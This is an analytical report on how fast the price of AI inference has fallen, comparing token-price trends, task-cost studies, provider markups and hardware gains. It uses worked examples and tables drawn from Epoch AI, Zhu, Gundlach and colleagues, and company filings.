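Half of the total fall in the hedonic index came in February and September 2025. The largest contributions came from new models: DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 in September. Prices of existing models hardly changed in either month. An annual rate calculated from such data depends heavily on the dates chosen. Starting one month later, after the February drop, lowers Zhu's rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

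DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which Epoch AI excluded. Including them at their token prices can make the index fall faster than the cost of finished work. Zhu could not establish that this cost has fallen.

The hedonic index's monthly changes from January to July 2026 add up to a rise of about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The period is too short and the estimate too uncertain to show that prices have stopped falling. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by an average of 13× per year since 2023, but that average doesn't show what happened in 2026 alone. The pause is a good reason not to extend a rate from 2024 or 2025 into later years.

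The first version of Zhu's paper reported a faster decline, 0.73 per year, because it included August 2026. Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived pages, and the two sources covered very different sets of listings. The median change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so the apparent drop in August came from the change of source. The November 2026 version leaves that month out.

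### How suspect benchmarks affect the rate

Zhu's capability scale relies on ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Contamination would make later models score better on a benchmark than their general capability predicts. Zhu checked for this by testing whether equally capable models from different years scored differently on each benchmark. They did on six of the nine benchmarks with enough data, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI also used. Contamination could explain these results, but so could other differences between models from different years.

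Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998. The rate of price decline changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu treated errors in the capability estimates:

- Taking the estimates at face value, the annual fall in the logarithm of price dropped from 0.89 to 0.38.
- With a standard correction for measurement error, it dropped from 0.75 to 0.35.
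- With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it dropped from 0.51 to 0.34, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no real change.

The method chosen in advance replaces each capability estimate with 20 random draws from its range of uncertainty. The draws are made without using prices, which weakens the measured relationship between price and capability and so lowers the estimated decline. Zhu does not know which method is right. The full range, from 0.34 to 0.89, corresponds to prices falling by 1.4× to 2.4× per year.

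The rate can change while the ranking stays the same because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale. Suppose the better of two models costs twice as much. If the scale puts them one unit apart, an extra unit of capability doubles the price, so a new model that is one unit better at the same price counts as a 50% price cut. If the scale puts them two units apart, an extra unit raises the price by only 41%, and the same one-unit improvement counts as a 29% cut. In Zhu's data, removing the suspect benchmarks roughly halved the estimated price of extra capability, if the estimates are taken at face value.

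Epoch AI's trends do not depend on these distances, only on whether a model reaches the threshold. Contamination can still distort the trends by letting a cheap model reach the threshold too early. The stable ranking in Zhu's audit is weak evidence against this, because it combines results from dozens of benchmarks, while each of Epoch AI's trends uses one.

### The closest match for catch-up progress

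A cheapest-model trend is the closest counterpart of catch-up progress because both follow the models that set a new low at a fixed score, one in dollars and the other in training compute. A matched-model index of training compute would show no progress however quickly developers improved their methods, because a finished model's training compute never changes. A hedonic index is closer to a regression on all models, like the one that gave Ho, Denain and colleagues a rate of 20× per year. Zhu's 1.7× describes the whole market in 2025 and 2026, while the 16× median for catch-up progress describes record-breaking models from 2023 to 2025, so comparing them doesn't show that training efficiency improved much faster than prices fell.

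Even the closest match is imperfect, because a provider can cut the price of an existing model without training a new one. OpenAI did this in September 2022, when it cut GPT-3's price from $60 to $20 per million tokens. Epoch AI counted this as a new low price, but the cut has no counterpart in the catch-up calculation. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the analyst also expected that leaving out commercial models with unknown training compute would make catch-up progress look slower than it was. If so, the gap between falling prices and falling training compute is smaller than it appears in the data.

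### What buyers actually pay

Customers get the full price decline shown by a cheapest-model trend only if their requirements stay the same and they switch whenever a cheaper model meets them. Customers who stay with one model see price changes closer to those in the matched-model index. Those who always buy the best model may see no decline in token prices. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's o1, its leading model in late 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

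*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* likewise found almost no trend in the prices of flagship models, with time explaining only 3% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper defines flagship models as those costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that drops out of the group.

An index that reflected typical buyers would give more weight to the models they use most. Zhu could apply such weights to only 56 models, using 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. The hedonic index for these models fell about 7× per year without the weights (1.94 in natural logarithms) and about 22× with them (3.07). The sample is too small and unusual to correct the main index, but it shows that ignoring usage can understate the decline as well as overstate it.

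All these series use list prices, but many customers pay less. Providers offer discounts for large commitments, for work that can wait, and for input that repeats earlier text, and large companies negotiate private contracts. Discounts affect the rate of decline only if they change over time. If the average discount grew from 10% to 30% in a year, customers would go from paying 90% of the list price to 70%, an extra fall of about 1.3×. That would add only about 6% to the logarithm of a 50× decline, but about half to the logarithm of Zhu's 1.7× decline. Zhu found no public data showing whether discounts have grown or shrunk.

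## From the price of a token to the price of a finished task

Models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job, especially if they reason before answering, so token price is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026), a Brooks Review blog post, illustrates this for models on sale in August 2026 by multiplying each model's output price by its average number of output tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

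| Model | Index score | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens per task | Output cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $50.00 | 32,000 | $1.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $25.00 | 37,000 | $0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $30.00 | 26,000 | $0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $15.00 | 48,000 | $0.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | $0.28 | 78,000 | $0.02 |

Claude Opus 5 costs less per token than GPT-5.6 Sol but 19% more per task, because it writes more. Sol costs twice as much per token as Kimi K3 but only 8% more per task. These figures are approximate because several of the token counts were inferred and the cost of input was left out. A task costs 42% less with Opus 5 than with Fable 5 when only output is counted, but 26% less when all tokens are included.

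### Computing the price of a task

Providers distinguish several kinds of tokens:

- New input is text that the model has not processed before, such as a question or a document.
- Cached input repeats text from an earlier request. The provider has stored the results of processing it and charges less, often about a tenth of the normal input price.
- Reasoning tokens are the working that a model writes before its answer. Providers normally charge the output price for them, even if they hide them from the customer.
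- Visible output is the answer itself.

With prices in dollars per million tokens, the price of a task is:

**task price = [new input × input price + cached input × cached price + (reasoning + visible output) × output price] ÷ 1,000,000**

Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The table compares a hard science question with a programming task that takes 40 steps. At each step, the software that runs the model sends it the whole conversation again, so nearly all the input is repeated text.

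| Kind of token | Science question: tokens | Cost | Programming task: tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 500 | $0.001 | 80,000 | $0.16 |
| Cached input | 0 | $0 | 1,920,000 | $0.38 |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | $0.080 | 12,000 | $0.12 |
| Visible output | 300 | $0.003 | 8,000 | $0.08 |
| Total | 8,800 | $0.084 | 2,020,000 | $0.74 |

Reasoning makes up 95% of the price of the science question. Without it, the question would cost $0.004, so turning reasoning on multiplies the price by 21 while the token price stays the same. For the programming task, the discount on cached input matters most. At the full input price, the task would cost $4.20.

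A blended token price misstates the price of both tasks. With Epoch AI's weighting, which counts input three times as heavily as output, this model's price is $4 per million tokens. At that rate, the science question would cost $0.035, less than half its true price, and the programming task would cost $8.08, about eleven times its true price.

Many reasoning models also let customers choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, so a model with one token price can have several task prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) published costs per task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. At maximum effort, Terra cost $0.55 and Luna $0.21. For every effort setting Terra offered, some setting of Sol or Luna gave a better score at no extra cost or the same score for less. Finding the cheapest way to reach a given score therefore requires comparing effort settings as well as models.

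### Estimating the trend from benchmark costs

Gundlach and colleagues assembled what they believe is the largest dataset on the price of running benchmarks. They took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, dated April 2024 to November 2025, and used the lowest price any provider offered for each model. They multiplied these prices by the token counts Epoch AI recorded when it tested the models. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software.

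For each benchmark, the researchers fitted this equation, apart from an error term:

- ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, and t is time in years. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at any one time. β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. That price falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) per year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means it falls 5.3× per year.

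The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), so an improvement from 50% to 75% counts the same as one from 75% to 90%. The researchers chose the logit because a score cannot go above 100%, and because earlier work had found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows.

For their main results, they removed every model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier model, since customers would have little reason to buy it. Unlike Epoch AI, they kept expensive models that no earlier, cheaper model had outscored.

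| Benchmark | Undominated models: factor per year | 90% interval | Data points | All models: factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4×–11.5× | 53 | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3×–25.9× | 42 | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7×–32× | 13 | 1.6× |

A factor below 1× means that the price rose, so the result for SWE-bench Verified is compatible with no decline. The price data for that benchmark are also weaker, because cached tokens made up a significant part of its cost and the archived pages didn't list prices for them. The researchers applied current cached-token prices to the whole period, reasoning that developers rarely change the price of a proprietary model after release.

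The intervals for the other two benchmarks are probably too narrow, because the equation treats the data points as independent although several may come from the same model with the same score. When a model's price changed, the researchers counted the new price as a separate data point, so 93 models produced 138 prices on GPQA Diamond before they removed any.

The estimate also depends on which quantity the equation predicts. Benchmark scores only roughly measure the quality that customers pay for, and random error in them makes β₁ too small. Because scores rose over the period, this makes the estimated price decline too small as well. For another purpose, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the score from price and time instead. Among undominated models on GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 0.68 per year at a fixed price, and by 0.57 for each tenfold increase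 in price. (They do not state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 agrees with their other results.) A year of progress therefore raised the score by the same amount as a price increase of 0.68/0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten, or about 16×. This version has the opposite bias, since it treats random variation in prices as real. The true rate probably lies between 5.3× and 16× per year.

The rates of price decline for each band of GPQA Diamond scores, from 1.7× per year in the lowest to 31× in the highest, are based only on the cheapest models in that band. The researchers suggest that developers of more capable models may have made more use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs. In the middle band, from 40% to 60%, prices dropped suddenly instead of following a steady trend, and the researchers attribute the drop to competition.

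### Paying for correct answers

The cost of a benchmark run includes the questions that the model gets wrong. Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues (2025) proposed a different measure, cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

- cost-of-pass = price of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

Suppose one model costs $0.01 per attempt and is right 10% of the time, while another costs $0.30 and is right 90% of the time. The first needs ten attempts on average to produce a correct answer, so a correct answer costs $0.10, compared with $0.33 for the second. The first model is the better choice if the customer can check answers cheaply, for instance by running code the model wrote. If the customer has to rely on a single answer, a 10% success rate is too low, however cheap the model is. A price trend measured at a fixed score of 80% would include only the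 second model.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues found that cost-of-pass fell by 24.5× per year on MATH-500 and by 3.2× per year on the 2024 AIME problems. Both are mathematics tests, so the rate varies more than sevenfold even within one subject. Gundlach and colleagues' own rate for mock AIME problems falls between the two.

### Following the cheapest route to a score

The cost of a task can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached that score at low effort with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only by a factor of about 3, which implies that each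 of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much.

A trend in the lowest token price would have left out GPT-5.2, because its tokens were more expensive than o4-mini's. It would have shown no progress between the two models, even though the price of the result fell by two thirds. Token prices can also overstate progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small reasoning model in the catch-up comparison, used about seven times as many tokens on its benchmarks as the older model it outperformed, so its token price alone would make it look cheaper than it was.

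A 3× fall in eight months equals 5.2× per year. That is one comparison on one benchmark, but Epoch AI gives a similar figure for the overall trend, "very roughly" 5× to 10× per year. The essay's explanations are smaller models that match larger ones, cheaper hardware, more efficient ways of running models, and shorter reasoning. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. According to the essay, small models trained on the outputs of larger ones also tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be less reliable elsewhere. If so, the price of real work has fallen more slowly than these figures suggest.

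Epoch AI followed this with a larger study, *The plunging price of thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. As Zhu describes the method, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits. This extends the cheapest-model method from the price of a token to the price of a task. A model can be the cheapest because its tokens cost less, because it uses fewer of them, or because it reaches the same score at a lower effort setting.

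Emberson and Roodman's average rate of 13× per year since 2023 equals a fall of about 47% per quarter. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, gives some of their more detailed results, which the table converts to annual rates.

| What is measured | Fall per quarter | Equivalent factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average across five benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
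| Game-based puzzles | 39%–43% | 7×–9× |
| Mathematics problems | 50%–52% | 16×–19× |
| A level of performance when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75× |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The last two rows matter most for comparison with other studies. The cost of a new capability falls very quickly at first and then much more slowly, a pattern that was pronounced on three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest, as one possible explanation, that the first company to provide a capability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up.

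The report also compares AI with older technologies such as batteries and electricity. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that the comparison uses the cost of answering one GPQA Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25%. The part of the cost curve before 2023 is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research, so it isn't independent evidence that prices were already falling at that rate.

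OpenAI claims a drop in the same range. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* puts Luna's cost per task at roughly 6% of the cost for comparably performing models that were among the best a year earlier, a drop of about 17× in a year. OpenAI was promoting its own model and chose the comparison, so the figure is better evidence of what a customer could save in a favourable case than of the average trend.

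### Why these rates are lower than 50× per year

Epoch AI's median decline of 50× in token prices is 9.4 times as high as the 5.3× decline Gundlach and colleagues found in the cost of running GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Their data start later, they consider token counts, and their sample is larger, with almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The later start is a poor explanation, since Epoch AI's rate was higher after the start of 2024, so that leaves the token counts and the larger sample.

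Token counts can explain the whole difference between 50× and 5.3× only if the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score grew by 9.4× per year. Reasoning models can increase token use that quickly, but Epoch AI left them out of its token-price series. The remaining models answered without long reasoning, so their token counts probably changed much less. Converting Epoch AI's own series to task prices would therefore be unlikely to bring 50× down to 5.3×. Including reasoning models could change the result in either direction, because they use more tokens but can also reach a score that would otherwise require a larger, more expensive model.

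The choice of models and score levels explains more of the difference. Using task prices and the same late period, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31× per year in their highest score band, which is 88% of a 50× fall on a logarithmic scale. For that band, they followed the cheapest models, much as Epoch AI did. Their 5.3× figure combines all score levels and includes expensive models as well as cheap ones.

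Emberson and Roodman's results suggest why the score level matters so much. Their annualized rates of decline range from 75× for a new level of performance to 4.7× for one that is two years old, a range that includes both 50× and 5.3×. Epoch AI's token-price trends all start from new records, so they include many of the steep early falls. The lowest band in Gundlach and colleagues' data covers scores below 40%. More than a year before their data began, GPT-4 had scored 33%, so the data miss much of the early fall.

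Overfitting to benchmarks may explain some of the remaining difference. In a note to its 2026 essay, Epoch AI described its earlier token-price series as less than ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and to training aimed at particular tests. Epoch's later estimates, 5× to 10× and then 13×, are much closer to those of Gundlach and colleagues. The two groups' estimates now differ by a factor of two or three, which is within the uncertainty of the GPQA Diamond estimate.

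These rates apply to a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running whichever model is currently the best has risen.

### Task prices across the whole market

Zhu tested whether task prices have also fallen across the whole market, but could not establish that they have. Zhu calculated task prices by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens it uses to complete a fixed set of tests, then applied the hedonic method to them to produce three series with different periods and estimation windows.

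| Series | Period | Task price after a year, as a multiple of the starting price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025–July 2026 | 1.36 | 0.54–4.3 |
| Overlapping 7-month windows | September 2025–July 2026 | 2.2 | 0.85–5.8 |
| Overlapping 13-month windows | March–July 2026 | 0.62 | 0.23–1.9 |

Two of the central estimates show a rise and one shows a fall, but all three intervals include a factor of 1, meaning no change. Zhu reported a result for task prices in the paper's first version but withdrew it in the November 2026 version because the data do not support it.

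The token counts are the main problem. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine a price from one month with a token count from a later one. If a provider made a model reason for longer or shorter in between, the series would not show it. Zhu also counted only output tokens, so the results are of little use for long programming tasks, where repeated input can account for half the cost.

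A 13× annual fall would leave the task price at 0.08 of its starting value, which is below all three of Zhu's intervals. But the two studies cover largely different models, so this does not show that Zhu's data contradict Emberson and Roodman. Zhu had task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. If we count each model once for every month it held that position, Zhu's data cover 54 of 578 cases. Zhu concludes that the 13× rate cannot be tested with these data.

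The two methods would probably disagree even with complete data, because a hedonic index covers the whole market, not just the cheapest models. Finding out whether finished tasks have become cheaper across the market would require monthly token counts for each model and effort setting, alongside the prices.

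## From price charged to cost of serving

The price of a task is the cost of serving it times the markup, so if the markup stays constant, price falls by the same factor as cost. For example, if a provider always charges four times its cost, a 3× fall in cost produces a 3× fall in price. Converting a price trend into a cost trend therefore requires knowing only how much the markup changed, not its level.

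Suppose a task costs $1.00 to serve and the provider charges $4.00. A year later the cost has fallen 3×, to $0.33, and competition has pushed the markup down from 4× cost to 2×, so the customer pays $0.67. The price has fallen 6×, twice as much as the cost. On a logarithmic scale, the lower markup accounts for 39% of the fall in price. If the markup had instead risen to 8×, the customer would have paid $2.67, a fall of only 1.5×.

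Companies usually report a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The markup is 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin), so a margin of 50% means a markup of 2, and a margin of 75% means a markup of 4.

Markups cannot fall for long, because a provider that charges less than its costs loses money, so falling markups can explain only a limited part of a large price fall. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 312-fold in 1.75 years, from GPT-4's price to Phi 4's. Even if OpenAI had charged ten times its costs for GPT-4 and Phi 4 had sold at cost, the drop in markup would explain only 40% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The cost of serving would still have fallen 31-fold, or about 7× per year.

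### Using open-weight models to estimate the effect

Providers rarely publish the cost of serving a particular model, so Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much markups had changed. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so any company with suitable chips can run it and sell access. If one host charges much more than its costs, another can undercut it. This competition should keep prices close to costs, so the price trend for these models should mostly reflect changes in cost. The developer of a closed model faces no such competition from other hosts and can charge a high markup until someone else offers an equally good model.

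The same researchers, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, had tried this approach in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. They sorted models into three bands by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tracked the price of the cheapest open-weight model in each band. Prices fell by 7× to 28× per year, with a geometric mean of about 12×. They also fitted a regression to models scoring between 40 and 70, including those that weren't the cheapest, and found a fall of about 3× per year for output prices and 4× for blended prices.

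The prices for every model, including the older ones, are from mid-2025. All the hosts were therefore using the hardware of that time, so cheaper chips cannot explain the trend. Dividing the rates of price decline by the improvement in hardware would correct for hardware twice.

The later paper uses prices from the time and compares the trend for all models with that for open-weight models. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the effect of falling markups. The table shows this calculation for the full samples and for the undominated models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

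| Benchmark and sample | All models: factor per year | Open-weight models: factor per year | Implied fall in markup per year | Share of the price fall (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, undominated | 5.3× | 4.6× | 1.2× | 9% |
| Mock AIME, undominated | 11.7× | 4.7× | 2.5× | 37% |
| GPQA Diamond, full sample | 3.8× | 1.2× | 3.1× | 85% |
| Mock AIME, full sample | 7.0× | 2.7× | 2.6× | 50% |

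For the undominated models, falling markups lowered prices by a factor of about 1.2 per year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 per year on the AIME problems. The "all models" group includes open-weight models, so markups on closed models alone may have fallen faster. Nearly all the models with results on SWE-bench Verified were closed, which ruled out a comparison on that benchmark.

These estimates are too uncertain to show that markups fell. The 90% intervals for open-weight models are 2.2× to 9.6× on GPQA Diamond and 1.9× to 11.3× on the AIME problems, about as wide as those for all models. If the two rates for each benchmark were independent, the interval for the markup effect would be roughly 0.4× to 3.4× on GPQA Diamond and 0.8× to 8× on AIME, where a factor below 1× means markups rose. The rates are not independent, because many of the same models contribute to both, so these intervals are only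 a rough guide.

The full samples suggest a larger effect, but the GPQA Diamond result is hard to believe. It implies that open-weight prices fell by only 1.2× per year, more slowly than hardware improved, which would mean that the models themselves became less efficient. More likely, many open-weight models were not designed to minimize price for a given score. Some are research projects, and others are better at tasks the benchmark doesn't cover. The undominated models are therefore a better basis for the estimate.

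### Whether open-weight prices match costs

The method assumes that the lowest price for an open-weight model is close to the cost of serving it, or at least that the ratio between them stays the same. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Hosts can charge less by serving customers more slowly. A chip can process many customers' requests together in a batch, and larger batches lower the cost of each token but make each customer wait longer. Two hosts with the same model and chips may therefore charge different prices because one answers faster. Using the cheapest host's price reduces this problem, although Gundlach and colleagues agreed in the discussion of their 2025 post that many hosts probably still set prices with speed in mind. These speed differences distort the price trend only if the cheapest hosts have become faster or slower over time.

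The cost of serving each token also depends on how many customers a host has, especially for mixture-of-experts models. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains this using DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Different requests need different parts of the model, so the chips may have to load nearly all of it to process a large batch. A host needs many simultaneous requests to spread the cost of loading it. A small host may therefore charge more than a large one without earning more profit, and its cost per token can fall simply because it gains customers.

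Even where anyone can host a model, some companies charge far more than it costs to run. The research group LMSYS ran DeepSeek's model on 96 rented Nvidia chips. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. At the measured speed, this equals about $2 per chip per hour with the chips always busy, so a host with idle periods would have higher costs per token. The developers of open-weight models often charge more than other hosts, which is why the method uses the lowest price from any host. Epoch AI's series does not, so it probably includes larger markups.

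Prices soon after a model's release are a particularly poor guide to costs. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of the model's release. Gains this large are unusual, since the software barely worked at first, but a host's costs can change a lot in the first month.

Promotional prices can fall below cost. Gundlach and colleagues removed all prices of zero for this reason, but the data would still include any host that charged a little but lost money. They also removed price rises that occurred when cheap hosts stopped offering old models. Removing only rises could make the decline look faster than it was.

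Finally, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year. A constant lag delays the price trend without changing its rate. If open-weight models were catching up, their prices at a given score would fall faster than costs across the industry, and the method would underestimate the fall in markups. It could overestimate the fall if closed developers improve their serving methods faster than open hosts, because it would treat their lower costs as lower markups. The comparison is least informative at the highest scores, where closed models have few open-weight rivals and prices fall fastest.

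Epoch AI said that lower profit margins might explain some of the price decline in its data, but that it had not found clear evidence of this. Its analysis did not model the causes of the decline, so the lack of clear evidence only weakly suggests that margins stayed the same.

### Evidence from providers' own figures

DeepSeek published an estimate of its serving costs in early 2025. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reports that running the V3 and R1 models costs $87,072 a day, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Theoretical daily revenue is $562,027, or about 6.5 times the cost. Revenue would therefore exceed costs by 545%, giving a gross margin of 85%.

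The real markup was lower, because the revenue figure assumes that customers paid R1's prices for every token, including $2.19 per million for output. Analytics Vidhya points out in *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* that V3 cost much less, DeepSeek offered discounts at night, and people could use its website and app for free. If average revenue per token had been half of what R1's prices imply, the markup would have been 3.2, and at a quarter it would have been 1.6. The cost estimate covers only renting chips for inference, not training or staff. It is also for a single day, so it cannot show whether the markup was rising or falling.

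Anthropic's accounts do allow a comparison over time. The company disclosed them in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and the markups in the table are calculated from its figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
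|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% |
| Markup | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Markup if free use counts as a serving cost | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Anthropic's average markup rose about sixfold in a year. Serving a dollar's worth of sales cost it $0.88 in the first period and $0.15 in the second, so its costs fell much faster than its prices. Counting the estimated cost of free use makes little difference. Anthropic also told investors that it made two models cheaper in September 2026 "while preserving our margins", which would mean that it passed all of the savings on to customers.

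Better algorithms may explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand grew faster than it had planned for, so its chips were probably busier in 2026. The company also uses the same chips for training, research and serving customers, and does not disclose how it divides their cost among these uses. Changing that division would by itself change the gross margin.

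The gross margin excludes the cost of developing models. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, reports that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic has to keep spending on new models to maintain its sales. OnlyCFO calculates that treating half of research and development as a cost of sales would reduce the gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%, a markup of 2.2. This adjusted margin is useful for judging whether the business is profitable, but a conversion from price to inference compute should leave development costs out. They are one reason a closed model can sell for well above its serving cost even when competition is strong, since its developer, unlike an independent host, has to pay for training.

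More recent figures suggest that computing costs have stopped falling relative to revenue. They rose from 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. These computing costs include training, so the margin on serving customers may not have fallen.

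Comparing companies is harder because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud resellers as revenue and records the resellers' share as a marketing cost, while some competitors count only what they receive. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that this makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. This method also raises the gross margin. If a customer pays $100, the reseller keeps $20, and serving costs $15, Anthropic's method gives a margin of 85%, while the other gives 81%. Anthropic's method suits converting list prices to serving costs, because the customer pays the full $100.

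*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion in 2025. Those costs include much more than serving customers, so dividing revenue by them does not give a markup. Figures for one year also cannot show a trend.

Anthropic's rising markup and the open-weight estimates can both be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is an average across its sales, most of which come from its newest models. A cheapest-model trend starts with a new model and ends with a different one, often from another company, that reaches the same score years later. If new models sell at high markups and older levels of performance sell close to cost, the markup falls along each such trend even while the leading companies' margins rise. Higher markups on new models would then make future price trends steeper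 without any extra efficiency gain.

The open-weight estimates are therefore more relevant to prices at a fixed score than any one company's margin is. Dividing Epoch AI's median price decline of 50× per year by a markup effect of 1.2× to 2.5× implies that costs fell 20× to 42× per year. This assumes that markups fell as quickly in Epoch AI's data, which begin in 2021, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

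## From dollars to compute

A dollar buys more computing each year, so the cost of serving a model would fall even if the model never changed. Converting a fall in cost to a fall in compute means removing that effect. The relation between them is:

- fall in serving cost = fall in FLOP × gain in peak performance per dollar × gain in utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into serving customers. Suppose the cost of a task falls 4× in a year while a dollar buys 1.5× as much peak performance. If utilisation stays the same, the task takes 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.7× fewer operations than before. If utilisation also doubles, it takes only 1.3× fewer. Published estimates usually divide by a hardware trend and ignore utilisation.

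### How fast hardware has improved

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the trend that Gundlach and colleagues used. To calculate it, Epoch AI divided the inflation-adjusted price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight to get a price per chip. An older Epoch AI study found a similar rate for 16-bit arithmetic, 1.35× per year, or a doubling every 2.3 years.

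The current estimate of 1.49× per year (90% interval 1.36× to 1.66×) comes from a different method, in which Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money buyers spent on them. Without the adjustment for inflation, the rate is 1.45×, which is slightly better for comparison with token prices because providers quote those in current dollars.

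Performance per dollar grew by only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips sold in 2025 offered 1.91× as much performance per dollar as those sold in 2024. A price trend for 2023 therefore needs a smaller correction for hardware improvement than one for 2025. But providers keep running older chips, so their average costs fall more smoothly and lag behind gains in new chips' performance per dollar.

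Epoch AI's trend uses purchase prices, but many hosts rent their chips, and rents depend on demand as well as the price of new hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which would tend to push rents up. The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term capacity later that year also suggest upward pressure on rents.

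Studies of serving costs give only a rough idea of hourly prices. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes $2 an hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip that preceded Blackwell. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the cost of owning and running a 96-chip cluster at $252 an hour, or $2.63 per chip. These figures are inputs to cost calculations, not records of market rents, so they cannot show a trend. The conversion from dollars to compute depends on that trend. If a host rents the same chips at the same price all year, its cost per unit of peak performance stays the same, and the fall in serving cost needs no adjustment. If the rent rises by a quarter, the factor by which serving cost fell has to be multiplied by 1.25 to give the fall in compute.

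### A 30% gain in performance per dollar

If a dollar buys 30% more performance, the cost of the same computing falls by 23%, to 1/1.3 = 77% of what it was. Removing the effect of hardware therefore means dividing each rate of price decline by 1.3. In their appendix, Gundlach and colleagues instead treated Rahman's trend as a 30% annual fall in cost, so they multiplied each rate by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43.

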